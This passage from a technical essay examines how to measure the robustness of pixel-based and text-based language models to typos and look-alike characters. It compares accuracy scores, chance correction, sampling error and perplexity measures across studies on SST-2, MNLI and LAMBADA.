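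They did not run the frozen models on noisy text. Such a test would show how noise affects the pretrained representations, but a frozen PIXEL would start only 17 points above guessing. It would have little accuracy to lose, so a flat curve would be weak evidence of robustness.

### BERT and PIXEL under typos

For their noise test, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 24,000 clean examples from SST-2 and, separately, 24,000 from MNLI. MNLI is a three-class task like the one Eger and Benz used, so random guessing is about 33% accurate. They added noise with MulTypo, Zhao and colleagues' program for inserting typing errors, and gave every model the same corrupted sentences.

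MulTypo's ratio counts typos per word, so 40% noise affects only about 8% of letters if words average five letters. Accuracies for some of the models, in percent:

| Task | Model | Clean | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| SST-2 | mBERT | 90.2 | 88.9 | 86.7 | 85.1 | 78.4 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | 93.9 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
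| SST-2 | PIXEL-base | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| SST-2 | PIXEL-tiny | 62.7 | 63.0 | 61.6 | 62.6 | 60.9 |
| MNLI | BERT | 76.2 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 83.2 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
| MNLI | PIXEL-base | 62.2 | 60.9 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| MNLI | PIXEL-tiny | 36.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

The accuracy of PIXEL-base, the version in the frozen-body comparison, falls much more slowly than BERT's on both tasks as noise increases. On SST-2 it overtakes BERT somewhere between 20% and 40% noise. On MNLI it almost catches up but stays 0.3 points behind.

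At 40% noise, BERT's average token count also grew, by 29.8% on SST-2 and 29.1% on MNLI. PIXEL reads image patches of fixed size, and its patch count fell by about 1%, probably because some typos delete a letter. If a clean word is about one token, each typo added roughly three quarters of a token to BERT's input, as well as changing existing tokens.

Eger and Benz suspect that some of RoBERTa's losses came from longer inputs exceeding its length limit, which cuts off the end of the sentence. With a limit of 64 tokens, a 50-token sentence that grows by 30% would reach 65 tokens and be truncated. Counting the truncated inputs at each noise ratio shows whether this is happening.

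Tang and colleagues attribute PIXEL's robustness partly to avoiding this fragmentation. That is plausible, but other factors must also affect robustness. RoBERTa also uses subwords, yet it lost only 7.8 points on SST-2, compared with 18.8 for BERT. It also beat PIXEL-base at every noise level on both tasks. PIXEL-M4, a multilingual version of PIXEL, also lost 7.8 points. The models differ in training data, architecture and training objective, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of replacing tokens with pixels.

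The noise ratio at which PIXEL overtakes BERT also depends on the amount of labelled data. With 2,000 SST-2 examples, BERT averaged 89.9% on clean text and PIXEL 65.9%, a gap of 24 points. In the noise test, with 24,000 examples, the gap was about 7 points. Tai and colleagues list 92.6% for BERT and 89.6% for PIXEL with the full training set of about 67,000, a gap of 3 points. PIXEL would probably overtake BERT at a lower noise ratio with the full training set, and might not overtake it at all with 2,000 examples.

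### Failed training runs

A noise test requires a model that has learned the task, and PIXEL often failed to learn it. Tang and colleagues trained PIXEL and BERT on MNLI at six learning rates, with ten random seeds each. They counted a run as successful if its training loss was below 1.0 and its training accuracy above 50% after ten passes through the data. All 60 BERT runs succeeded, compared with 33 of the 60 PIXEL runs. Raising PIXEL's learning rate from 0.00004 to 0.00005 cut its successful runs from nine of ten to zero.

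Some of these runs may have needed more training. In a longer experiment with its own settings, PIXEL learned the task with seven of ten seeds, and its best checkpoint came after a median of 21 passes through the training data, compared with 3 for BERT on the same seeds. A tester who trains both models on BERT's usual schedule may get a PIXEL model that has learned nothing.

The starting weights also mattered. Tang and colleagues took two seeds that had failed before and ran each five times from each set of starting weights. Only one of the ten runs succeeded from the original PIXEL weights. All ten succeeded after PIXEL was first trained to recognise paraphrases, and nine after it was first trained to sort Bible verses by topic.

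Other failures are harder to notice because they don't show up in training accuracy. In ten SST-2 runs that differed only in their seed, PIXEL reached more than 99.8% accuracy on the training examples every time. Eight of the runs scored between 85.7% and 88.0% on the development set, but the other two scored 68.6% and 68.1%.

Failed training runs tend to produce flat accuracy curves. PIXEL-tiny lost only 0.5 points on MNLI, the smallest drop of all eight models, but it started only three points above guessing. Tang and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. A study should report clean accuracy next to every robustness score, along with the number of training runs that failed.

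### Four summary scores

Four commonly used scores compare the clean accuracy a with the noisy accuracy b, and one also uses the chance level c.

*Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen-3 4B on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short text. Random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was 73.64% on clean text and averaged 58.22% over five kinds of noise, such as random capitals and repeated letters.

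| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | a − b | 15.4 points |
| Relative drop | (a − b) / a | 20.9% |
| Retained accuracy | b / a | 79.1% |
| Robustness score | 100 × (b − c) / (a − c) | 68.3 |

Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop in accuracy, while Eger and Benz report the retained accuracy, s(p)/s(0). The two always add up to 100%, so they rank models identically. The robustness score comes from the paper on H-Net, a model that reads bytes and learns how to group them. It is the retained accuracy with chance level subtracted from both s(p) and s(0) before dividing.

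Subtracting chance accuracy makes a large difference when a model is close to guessing. Under Zéroe's visual noise at p = 0.8, RoBERTa's accuracy on the three-class task fell from 90.41% to 34.37%. It retained 38% of its original accuracy, but only about 2% when chance is subtracted from both scores. Eger and Benz draw the guessing level as a line in their plots so that readers don't mistake near-chance accuracy for retained ability.

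The robustness score is unreliable when clean accuracy is barely above chance, because its denominator is then very small and a few lucky answers can change the score greatly. When clean accuracy is at or below chance, the score is meaningless, so the model should not get one.

All of these ratios can also rise when clean accuracy falls. When Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on noisy HellaSwag text, its robustness score rose from 59.7 to 68.7. Noisy accuracy rose from 54.10% to 57.23%, but clean accuracy fell from 73.76% to 71.90%. If clean accuracy had stayed the same, the score would have been 66.1, so more than a quarter of the gain came from the drop in clean accuracy.

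### When the scores disagree

Bao and colleagues also converted Llama 3.2 3B into a byte-level model. They noticed that it nearly always ended its groups of bytes just before a space, which is a poor rule when noise adds or removes spaces. In one variant they penalised the model for doing so:

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.2 3B | 73.76% | 54.10% | 19.7 points | 26.7% | 59.7 |
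| Byte-level, with penalty | 58.50% | 44.05% | 14.5 points | 24.7% | 56.9 |

The penalised model looks more robust than the original by absolute and relative drop in accuracy, but less robust once chance is subtracted. It started 33.5 points above chance and lost 43% of that margin, while the original started 48.8 points above chance and lost 40%. Bao and colleagues describe the penalised model as the least sensitive to noise, but acknowledge that it is less accurate on clean text. The original is the better choice because it is about ten points more accurate even on noisy text.

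Tang and colleagues' results show a similar reversal. On SST-2 at 40% noise, PIXEL-tiny lost less accuracy than PIXEL-base, both in points (1.8 against 3.0) and in relative terms (2.9% against 3.5%). But PIXEL-base retained more of its above-chance accuracy, about 92% against about 86% for PIXEL-tiny.

Subtracting chance is the better default for classification, but no single score can replace the accuracies a and b. Readers can compute whichever score they prefer from a and b, but they can't recover both accuracies from a score alone.

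### Crossing curves and scores near zero

Tai and colleagues' results for GPT-2 and PIXAR on LAMBADA show what happens when accuracy approaches zero. This is word prediction rather than classification.

| Share of letters replaced | GPT-2 | PIXAR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 13.8% |
| 0.01 | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.05 | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | 0.5% |
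| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.1% |

PIXAR overtakes GPT-2 in accuracy at a noise ratio between 0.05 and 0.1, but it does so earlier in retained accuracy, the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps. At 0.01, GPT-2 keeps 88% and PIXAR 66%, but at 0.05 PIXAR is slightly ahead, with 43% against 42%. Any claim that one model overtakes another at a certain ratio therefore has to specify the score used.

At a noise level of 0.3, PIXAR gets about 52 of the 5,153 passages right and GPT-2 at most two. Chance can't explain that difference, but neither model is useful with this much noise. By 0.05, both had already fallen below 7.3%, the accuracy of picking a random capitalised word from the passage. A ratio between the models would be misleading because GPT-2's accuracy rounds to zero, and dividing PIXAR's 1.0% by it could give almost any large number.

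The two models are also scored differently. PIXAR produces an image of a word, two text-recognition programs try to read it, and the answer counts as correct if either program finds the right word. Some of PIXAR's errors may therefore be failures of the recognition software, which would make PIXAR's measured accuracy too low at every noise ratio.

### Sampling error

An accuracy measured on n sentences has a standard error of

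√(a(1 − a) / n)

For SST-2's 872 development sentences, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points at an accuracy of 92% and 1.5 points at 73.5%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so an accuracy of 73.5% could easily be 71% or 76% on another sample of reviews. With the 1,821 recovered test sentences, the standard error at 73.5% would be 1.0 point.

Tang and colleagues do not state how many SST-2 sentences they used in their noise test, but the scores are consistent with the 872 sentences in the development set. If they used that set, PIXEL-base's odd rise from 81.7% at 20% noise to 82.6% at 40% amounts to eight sentences, well within sampling error. Its 9.1-point lead over BERT at 40% noise amounts to 79 sentences, much too large a difference for sampling error to explain.

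The comparison at 20%, where BERT leads by 2.5 points or 22 sentences, is less clear. Treating the two accuracies as independent gives the difference a standard error of 1.8 points, so the lead could be chance. But both models read the same sentences, and a paired test can use that. McNemar's test looks only at sentences that exactly one of the models labels correctly. If BERT alone is right on x of them and PIXEL alone on y, the test statistic is

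z = (x − y) / √(x + y)

A z value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models disagree on 100 sentences, x is 61 and y is 39, so z is 2.2 and BERT's lead is probably real. If they disagree on 200, x is 111 and y is 89, so z is only 1.6. The published accuracies fit both cases, so testers should save each model's label for every sentence.

For ratios such as the relative drop, the bootstrap is simpler. The script draws n sentences from the test set at random with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Each sentence's clean and noisy versions must be drawn together. Altıntaş and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions and compare pairs of models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, another paired method.

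The way they selected their benchmark's questions also makes the measured drop in accuracy slightly larger than the damage done by the noise. They tried out candidates on their own models and kept 40 basic general-knowledge questions that most models answered correctly. High clean accuracy leaves plenty of room to measure a drop, but some questions will have passed because several models guessed well, and that luck won't carry over to the noisy versions. With so few questions, the bootstrap should also draw whole questions rather than individual noisy versions, because models tend to get the versions of one question right or wrong together.

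### More draws or more sentences

Drawing the noise several times reduces only part of the error. If qᵢ is again the share of corruptions of sentence i that a model labels correctly, the variance of its accuracy over N sentences and R draws is

(V + W/R) / N

where V is the variance of qᵢ between sentences and W is the average of qᵢ(1 − qᵢ). More draws shrink only the second term.

Suppose a classifier always gets 70% of sentences right and 10% wrong, and gets the remaining 20% right in half of their corrupted versions. Its expected accuracy is 80%. On 872 sentences, the standard error is 1.35 points with one draw of noise per sentence, 1.17 with five, and 1.12 with an unlimited number. Doubling the number of sentences would reduce the error more than any number of extra draws. A script that treats five draws as 4,360 separate sentences would report a standard error of 0.61 points, about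 half the correct value.

Variation between training runs adds to this. For PIXEL on SST-2, it was far larger, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points across the ten seeds, mostly because of the two bad runs. When each model is trained only once, a difference in accuracy can easily be due to the seeds rather than the models.

### A classifier that collapses to one class

Under heavy noise, a classifier may give nearly every sentence the same label. If the test set has two equally frequent classes, its accuracy is then about 50%, the same as random guessing. Precision and recall distinguish the two cases. Recall is the share of a class's sentences that the model labels correctly, and precision is the share of the sentences it assigns to a class that belong to that class.

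Suppose a test set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, and two models both score 58%:

| | Positive recall | Positive precision | Negative recall | Negative precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Model B | 20% | 83% | 96% | 55% |

Model A makes the same number of errors on both classes, while Model B labels 880 of the 1,000 reviews negative. Model B may still be able to tell the classes apart if the noise has only shifted all its probabilities towards "negative". If its saved probabilities show that positive reviews still tend to get a higher positive probability than negative ones, a different decision threshold would recover some of the accuracy. That threshold should not be chosen using the labels of the noisy test set, because this would give Model B help that the other models did not get.

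Collapse also happens during training. Tang and colleagues do not report precision or recall, but four of their failed PIXEL runs on MNLI have exactly the same accuracy on held-out examples, 35.45%. Four models that guessed independently would be unlikely to match so exactly. They would match if all four gave every example the same label and that label was correct for 35.45% of the examples. The training losses fit this explanation, since all four are 1.098 or 1.099, and a model that gives each of three classes a probability of one third has a loss of ln 3, about 1.099.

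### Labels that no longer hold

The accuracy calculation assumes that the original label is still correct after corruption. Eger and Benz's definition of an attack requires it to preserve the label. But they also include a noise type that randomly shuffles all the letters of a word, even though they do not expect people to read it well. It was the third most damaging of their noise types on all three tasks, but readers might have failed on many of those sentences too.

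A label can also become wrong while the text stays readable, for example when a keyboard typo turns "a dull two hours" into "a full two hours".

The tester should also ask people to classify noisy sentences they haven't seen in clean form. Measuring how many characters people restore isn't enough, because one wrong character can reverse the meaning of a review and ten others may not matter. Suppose people give the original label to 97 of 100 clean sentences and 88 of 100 noisy ones. A model whose accuracy drops by nine percentage points is then as robust to the noise as the readers are.

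Testers may want to remove the sentences that readers mislabel. They should remove the same sentences for every model and at every noise ratio, including zero, so that every point on the curve comes from the same set. Readers have to finish labelling before anyone looks at the models' answers, because removing only the sentences that a model gets wrong would automatically raise its accuracy.

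## Comparing models whose perplexities differ by orders of magnitude

With noise at p = 0.5, the text-based model that Yang and colleagues tested has a perplexity of 79,457 on LAMBADA, and their pixel-based model has a perplexity of 485. The two numbers almost certainly measure different things, so the gap between them is not decisive. Even taken at face value, the text model's rise in perplexity is 229, 85 or 4.6 times as large as the pixel model's, depending on whether the rise is calculated as a difference, a ratio or a change in log perplexity.

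### Two models with different input layers

Both models are small versions of LLaMA, Meta's language model design, with 12 layers and 768 numbers representing each token. The text model looks up a token's 768 numbers in a learned table. The pixel model draws the token as an image 20 pixels high and 50 wide, then multiplies the 1,000 pixel values by a learned matrix to get its 768 numbers. The renderer scales the font to fit the image, so short tokens appear large and long ones small.

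After that, the two models have the same structure, ending in an output layer that assigns a probability to each of the same 32,001 tokens. Unlike PIXAR, which produces images of words, the image-reading model here predicts tokens, so it has an ordinary token perplexity.

Yang and colleagues trained both models on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of novels, for 100,000 steps, which took five hours on a single graphics card. The results therefore describe small, lightly trained, English-only models. The Munich Center for Machine Learning, where most of the team work, lists the paper as an August 2025 preprint, with no later version.

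Even on clean LAMBADA text, the pixel model has a lower perplexity than the text model, 139 against 269. One plausible reason is that "walk" and "walked" look alike, so what the pixel model learns about one helps with the other from the start. The text model has to learn a separate set of numbers for each word, and five hours of training is a short time to do that.

### Difference, ratio and logarithm

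The next table gives the published perplexities, with the same values converted to bits per token (the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity):

| p | Text model | In bits | Pixel model | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 269 | 8.07 | 139 | 7.12 |
| 0.1 | 18,581 | 14.18 | 185 | 7.53 |
| 0.2 | 46,543 | 15.51 | 242 | 7.92 |
| 0.3 | 63,840 | 15.96 | 311 | 8.28 |
| 0.4 | 73,288 | 16.16 | 393 | 8.62 |
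| 0.5 | 79,457 | 16.28 | 485 | 8.92 |

There are three ways to express the change between p = 0 and p = 0.5:

| Measure | Text model | Pixel model | Text ÷ pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in perplexity | 79,188 | 346 | 229 |
| Ratio of perplexities | 295.4 | 3.49 | 85 |
| Difference of logarithms | 8.21 bits | 1.80 bits | 4.6 |

The difference in perplexity is the least useful measure. An increase of 100 doubles a perplexity of 100 but hardly changes one of 79,000. The difference can also be misleading about which increase in noise does the most damage. By this measure, the text model's worst step is from p = 0.1 to p = 0.2, where its perplexity rises by 27,962. In bits, the first step is by far the worst, accounting for 6.11 of the 8.21-bit total increase.

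The ratio has a clear meaning as long as the scored tokens stay the same. A ratio of 3.49 means that noise divided the geometric mean probability of the correct token, taken over all tokens, by 3.49. The ratio is therefore a good way to describe one model's loss to a reader who isn't used to bits.

The difference of logarithms contains the same information and is the best default for comparing models. It equals the rise in average NLL, so the rises at each step sum to the total, and a tester can average it over sentences and calculate a standard error. The text model's rise is 6.40 bits per token larger than the pixel model's, and 2^6.40 is about 85, so the second and third rows of the table agree. The 4.6 in the last column is a quotient of two logarithms and is easy to misread as "4.6 times the perplexity".

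Percentage changes in the logarithm of perplexity are best avoided because they depend on the starting value. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* gives the example of a perplexity that falls from 100 to 90, which is a 10% reduction in perplexity but only about a 2% reduction in bits, from 6.64 to 6.49. A fall from 10 to 9 is also an improvement of 0.15 bits, but it is almost a 5% reduction because the starting value is lower. The text model's 295-fold rise in perplexity is only a doubling in bits, from 8.07 to 16.28.

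The range of noise ratios matters too, whichever measure the tester picks. Between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the text model's perplexity rises by 0.32 bits and the pixel model's by 0.64. A tester who started at 0.3 would miss most of the text model's degradation, which happens at lower noise ratios, and might conclude that it was the more robust of the two.

### Factors without their starting values

Yang and colleagues write that the pixel model's perplexity grows by at most 3.49, while the text model's increases 294 times. The 3.49 is the ratio of noisy to clean perplexity, 485 divided by 139. The printed values for the text model give a ratio of 295.4, so 294 seems to be the ratio minus one, or the increase divided by the clean perplexity. Calculated that way, the pixel model's figure would be 2.49.

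Another possible explanation is that some clean values in the paper were cut off rather than rounded, which would also explain why the pixel model's English perplexity is 138 in one table and 139 in another. If the text model's 269 was really 269.9, then 294 is a plain ratio after all.

At this size the distinction makes no practical difference, but for small factors it does. On SST-2, Yang and colleagues report that the text model's perplexity increases by a factor of 43 to 98,692, and that the pixel model's increases by 1.4 times to 1,073. They don't print the clean values, so a reader has to work backwards:

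| Model | Noisy perplexity | Clean, if the factor is a plain ratio | Clean, if it is the ratio minus one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 98,692 | 2,295 | 2,243 |
| Pixel | 1,073 | 766 | 447 |

The two readings give nearly the same rise for the text model, but for the pixel model one gives 0.49 bits and the other 1.26 bits, more than twice as much. Reporting both perplexities would have avoided this ambiguity.

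### A perplexity above the vocabulary size

Uniform guessing among 32,001 tokens has a perplexity of 32,001, or 14.97 bits per token. The text model is still slightly better than that at p = 0.1, but it is worse from p = 0.2. At p = 0.5, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct tokens is only 40% of the probability under uniform guessing. The pixel model's perplexity of 485 is 66 times lower than that of uniform guessing.

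A model's perplexity can exceed the guessing level only if the model gives some correct tokens extremely low probabilities. Suppose that at noise level p = 0.5, a fifth of the tokens still average 8.07 bits, as they do on clean text. The rest must then average 18.3 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 330,000.

Tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data are the most likely cause. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how each training step adjusts the model's output weights to make the correct token more likely and the others less likely. Tokens that never occur are always among the others, so their weights all move in a similar direction and the model learns to give them very low scores. These scores are appropriate for ordinary text, but when corrupted text makes one of these tokens the correct one, its low score greatly increases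 perplexity.

Land and Bartolo confirmed suspect tokens with repetitive prompts, which lead a model to give ordinary tokens a high probability but left the suspect ones below 1%. A model can partly adapt to noise it has just read, but a token that stays improbable even when repeated would limit this adaptation. They left fragments of characters out of this check, so we can only guess whether the result applies to single bytes.

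Single bytes are a common kind of untrained token, according to Land and Bartolo. Whether they explain the results here depends on the tokenizer. Yang and colleagues used LLaMA's type of tokenizer but trained it on their own English corpus, and they don't mention how it handles unfamiliar characters. If they kept LLaMA's byte fallback, most of the look-alike letters would have turned into byte tokens. If not, each would have become an unknown token, which the model may never have seen in training either. The results are consistent with both possibilities.

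Counting unknown tokens would not detect the first case. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that TinyLlama, a small model with byte fallback, produces no unknown tokens on any script tested, yet 93.6% of its tokens on Odia, an Indian language, carry no lexical content.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* that with the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3.8, bytes from non-ASCII characters make up only 0.043% of the tokens in English Wikipedia, or about one in 2,300. A model that had learned exactly this frequency would need 11.2 bits to predict that such a byte comes next, not counting the bits needed to predict which one. If each replacement takes two bytes, noise at p = 0.1 puts about 20 byte tokens into a passage of 100 letters. A smaller tokenizer trained only on English probably falls back on bytes more often than Qwen3.8's, but far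 less often than this on clean text.

The same study suggests that large multilingual models are less exposed. All four models that Zhang and colleagues examined had trained on every byte except the 13 that never occur in valid UTF-8, which were still at their initial values. Qwen3.8's tokenizer also hardly ever needs bytes for Russian, so it must have ordinary tokens for Cyrillic letters. This experiment therefore does not justify expecting a 295-fold rise from such a model.

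The text model's perplexity could also exceed the guessing level because Yang and colleagues averaged the perplexities of separate passages instead of pooling all tokens. To explain the whole excess at p = 0.5, the passages' average NLLs would need a standard deviation of about 1.35 nats. That is large for texts of 75 tokens or more, so averaging probably doesn't explain all of the excess.

### Different targets for the two models

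The main flaw in the comparison is that Yang and colleagues assumed, when evaluating the pixel model, that noise leaves a sentence's tokenization unchanged. They acknowledge in the paper's limitations section that in practice the tokenization nearly always changes, and they leave the problem for future work.

Suppose the clean word "doctor" is a single token, and noise replaces both o's with Cyrillic letters. Under the assumption, the pixel model receives one image of the whole corrupted word, which looks almost the same as the clean image. A real tokenizer would split the corrupted word into perhaps five pieces. The renderer would then draw five images, each showing one or two letters enlarged to fill the frame, and none would look like the image of "doctor". Yang and colleagues attribute the model's robustness to the visual similarity of the clean and noisy images, but that similarity depends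 on splitting the noisy text where the clean text was split.

The assumption also implies that the target at each position was the clean token, because the output layer can only assign probabilities to tokens in the vocabulary, and a corrupted word kept in one piece has no entry there. The pixel model's 485 is then a target perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts clean tokens after reading noisy ones.

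The text model was probably scored on retokenized noisy text, which would make its 79,457 a text perplexity. This is an inference, since Yang and colleagues don't describe its targets, but three things support it:

- They explain the text model's losses by saying that it interprets the noisy sentence as a different sequence of tokens, and they apply the assumption of unchanged tokenization only to the pixel model.
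- Once the number of tokens changes, the clean tokens no longer line up with the noisy ones. A standard perplexity script would simply score the noisy sequence.
- Perplexities above 32,001 would be surprising with clean targets. Even a model that ignored the context and knew only how common each token is would do far better than uniform guessing on English.

The last of these is the weakest, because a garbled context can also make a model confidently wrong about clean words. The pixel model's result for Russian supports it, though. On uncorrupted Russian sentences, whose Cyrillic tokens were rare in training, the pixel model has a perplexity of 298,420, more than nine times the vocabulary size, so reading images evidently does not prevent high perplexity on rare targets. Its perplexity of 485 on LAMBADA would be hard to explain if it had also had to predict the Cyrillic replacements.

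If the inference is right, only the text model had to predict which letters the program would replace, which adds loss that no model can avoid. The denominators also differ, because the pixel model's 1.80 bits are an average over a fixed set of tokens, while the text model's 8.21 bits are the gap between an average over clean tokens and an average over a larger number of noisy ones. If noise tripled the token count, the text model's loss per clean token would have risen from 8.07 bits to 48.8, so the published figure may understate how badly it predicted the noisy text.

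The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that noise leaves tokenization unchanged. If the same assumption were applied to the text model, its token numbers would not change, so it would receive clean input. Its perplexity would be 269 at every noise ratio, which is lower than the pixel model's from p = 0.3 onwards. Its ratio of noisy to clean perplexity would be exactly 1, against 3.49 for the pixel model. This would not be evidence of robustness, because the noise would never have reached the model. The pixel model does receive some of the noise, but it is still given the word boundaries of the clean text.

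### When the level and the ratio disagree

Yang and colleagues also tested both models on translations of LAMBADA. Nothing is corrupted here, so both models can be scored on the same tokens, and the comparison is much cleaner. The ratios compare each language with English:

| Language | Text model | Ratio | Pixel model | Ratio | Pixel model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 269 | 1 | 139 | 1 | 0.95 bits |
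| German | 20,195 | 75 | 16,858 | 121 | 0.26 bits |
| Spanish | 14,367 | 53 | 7,909 | 57 | 0.86 bits |
| French | 14,360 | 53 | 8,554 | 62 | 0.75 bits |
| Italian | 16,390 | 61 | 10,215 | 74 | 0.68 bits |

In German and the other three languages, the pixel model has the lower perplexity but the larger proportional rise. Yang and colleagues use the ratio to conclude that the text model generalises better to languages related to English, but the pixel model is better in all four languages if judged by the perplexity itself.

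The last column shows that the pixel model leads in all five languages but by less outside English, which explains the apparent contradiction. Someone choosing between the two models for German text should compare their levels, because the ratio measures how much of a model's ability in English carries over.

The ratio also penalises a model for performing well at the start. If both models had deteriorated to uniform guessing, the text model's ratio would be 119 and the pixel model's 230, although they would predict equally badly. The pixel model came close to this in German, where its perplexity is about half the vocabulary size. In a noise test, a model that performs better on clean text can therefore have the larger ratio without being worse at any noise level.

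For non-Latin scripts, both measures favour the pixel model. Yang and colleagues used 100 sentences from WMT24, a translation benchmark, and describe the pixel model's relative increases as several orders of magnitude smaller. Their own table shows less than that:

| Language | Text model's ratio | Pixel model's ratio | Text ÷ pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 2,627 | 1,068 | 2.5 |
| Chinese | 856 | 27 | 32 |
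| Japanese | 1,016 | 20 | 51 |
| Hindi | 461 | 25 | 18 |

The text model's and pixel model's perplexities differ by at most a factor of 51, which is less than two orders of magnitude. In Russian they differ by a factor of 2.5. The pixel model's perplexity in Russian is also far above the guessing level, which is easy to miss next to the text model's 1,302,480.

### The accuracy drops on SST-2

Comparing classification accuracy should avoid these problems. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of each frozen model and reported that accuracy fell by 0.3 for the pixel model and 0.6 for the text model.

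The second number is hard to believe. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a drop of 0.6, whether absolute or relative, must leave it at 0.4 or lower. A classifier that gave every review the same label would score about 0.5 on SST-2, and random guessing on 872 sentences would almost never score as low as 0.4. The implied accuracy is probably even lower than 0.4, because a frozen model of this size is unlikely to start near 1. If it started at 0.86, for example, an absolute drop of 0.6 would leave it at 0.26.

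A classifier could in principle score that low if noise systematically reversed its answers, but an error in the reporting seems more likely.

The pixel model's drop of 0.3 is possible, but it may be less impressive than it sounds. If its clean accuracy was 80%, it ended at chance. Yang and colleagues also report that its precision fell by 0.4 and its recall by 0.2, so these ended at 0.6 and 0.8 at best. If they refer to the positive class, then on a balanced test set

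accuracy = 1/2 + recall × (1 − 1 / (2 × precision))

With a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8, this gives an accuracy of 63%, or about 70% with the most favourable rounding. The pixel model's accuracy under heavy noise is therefore at most moderately above guessing. Reporting the clean and noisy accuracies side by side would have been much more informative than reporting the drops.

### What the experiment still supports

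The pixel model's lead on clean English text is sound, at least for one training run of each model. As noise increases, the pixel model loses only 0.3 to 0.4 bits for each additional tenth of the characters replaced, provided it is given the correct token boundaries. So its images of corrupted words preserve much of what it needs to predict the next clean token.

How much noise PIXAR received is less certain. Yang and colleagues replaced its font with Go Noto Current, in which some of the look-alikes may be indistinguishable from the original letters. As evidence that the images stay similar, they give the cosine similarity between a clean sentence and its noisy version, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. The value is 0.86 in the text and 0.89 in the figure caption. They don't give the similarity of two unrelated sentences, which could also be high because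 images of any two words share a lot of background. Without that comparison, a reader can't tell whether 0.86 is high.

The claim that pixel input helps under noise has better support elsewhere, including in the typo test by Tang and colleagues. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) gave pixel-based and text-based models the same corrupted LAMBADA passages and bAbI questions and scored the answers. At p = 0.1, the pixel models kept 54–83% of their clean accuracy and the text models kept 26–56%. This supports the direction of Yang and colleagues' result, but not a contrast of 294 to 3.49, which comes mostly from the scoring.

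### A comparison with shared clean targets

The original PIXAR test already had shared targets, since Tai and colleagues scored whether each model produced the clean answer word. The mismatch came in with the switch to perplexity. A tester can keep perplexity and still avoid it:

1. Corrupt each LAMBADA passage except its last word, and save the files.
2. Give both models the raw corrupted text. Each has to cut it up by its own rule, without access to the clean version.
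3. Score the clean last word. Add up the losses of its tokens, and average over words rather than tokens.
4. Score the same word after an unrelated clean passage. This shows how well the model does when the context is no help.
5. Compare the rise within each model, and use a paired bootstrap over whole passages for the uncertainty.

The second step is the difficult one for Yang and colleagues' model. It could retokenize the noisy text and render the resulting pieces, which requires no new training but destroys the familiar word images. Splitting the text at spaces and rendering whole words is more promising, but the model would need training on whole-word images because its original training split rarer words into pieces. The output layer can keep its 32,001 tokens either way, since the targets are clean.

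The fourth step gives the perplexities a meaningful zero point. Here is an example with invented numbers, in bits per target word:

| Context | Text model | Pixel model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Noisy, p = 0.2 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Unrelated | 11.0 | 10.5 |
| Benefit of the clean context | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Benefit of the noisy context | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Share of the benefit kept | 40% | 70% |

The text model's loss rises by 3.0 bits and the pixel model's by 1.5. The last row corresponds to retained accuracy with chance subtracted, and it is just as unreliable when a model gets almost no benefit from the clean context.

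The last words of LAMBADA passages are an unusual sample, with many names. To include ordinary words, the tester can pick several target words in each passage and score each one clean after corrupting all the text before it. Each target needs a separate run, because a word must be clean as a target but noisy as context for later words. Scoring every word this way would give the text model a figure similar in kind to the pixel model's figure in the published table. With five targets per passage, the test set needs about 26,000 runs per noise ratio, which is practical for models this small.

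Rescaling the published perplexities can't replace a new run. In *Ask a Local*, Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues (2025) note that perplexities are not generally comparable across models, because tokenizers, architectures and training data differ. They spot false statements by comparing several models' surprise at an answer, after rescaling each model's values to have the same mean and spread on the question, which all the models share. This common scale would not help if one model had to predict clean words and another corrupted ones. They also summarise each word by its most surprising token, which suits their purpose, but a noise test should sum the surprise over the word's tokens, because the sum corresponds to the probability of the whole word.

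Models that generate images, such as PIXAR and MIXAR, have no token probabilities from which to compute perplexity, so accuracy on the clean last word is the obvious measure for comparing them with text models. The rules for accepting an answer need to be equally lenient for both kinds of model. Hu and colleagues treat look-alike characters as equivalent when they read MIXAR's generated images, so a text model's answer should also count as correct if its only error is a look-alike Cyrillic letter.

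It would be worth running Yang and colleagues' pixel model twice on the same passages, once with its own token boundaries and once with the clean ones. The difference between the two results would show how much the clean boundaries help. If the model's advantage over the text model disappears without them, its apparent robustness came largely from those boundaries.

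## Bits per byte, and why perplexity and accuracy can disagree

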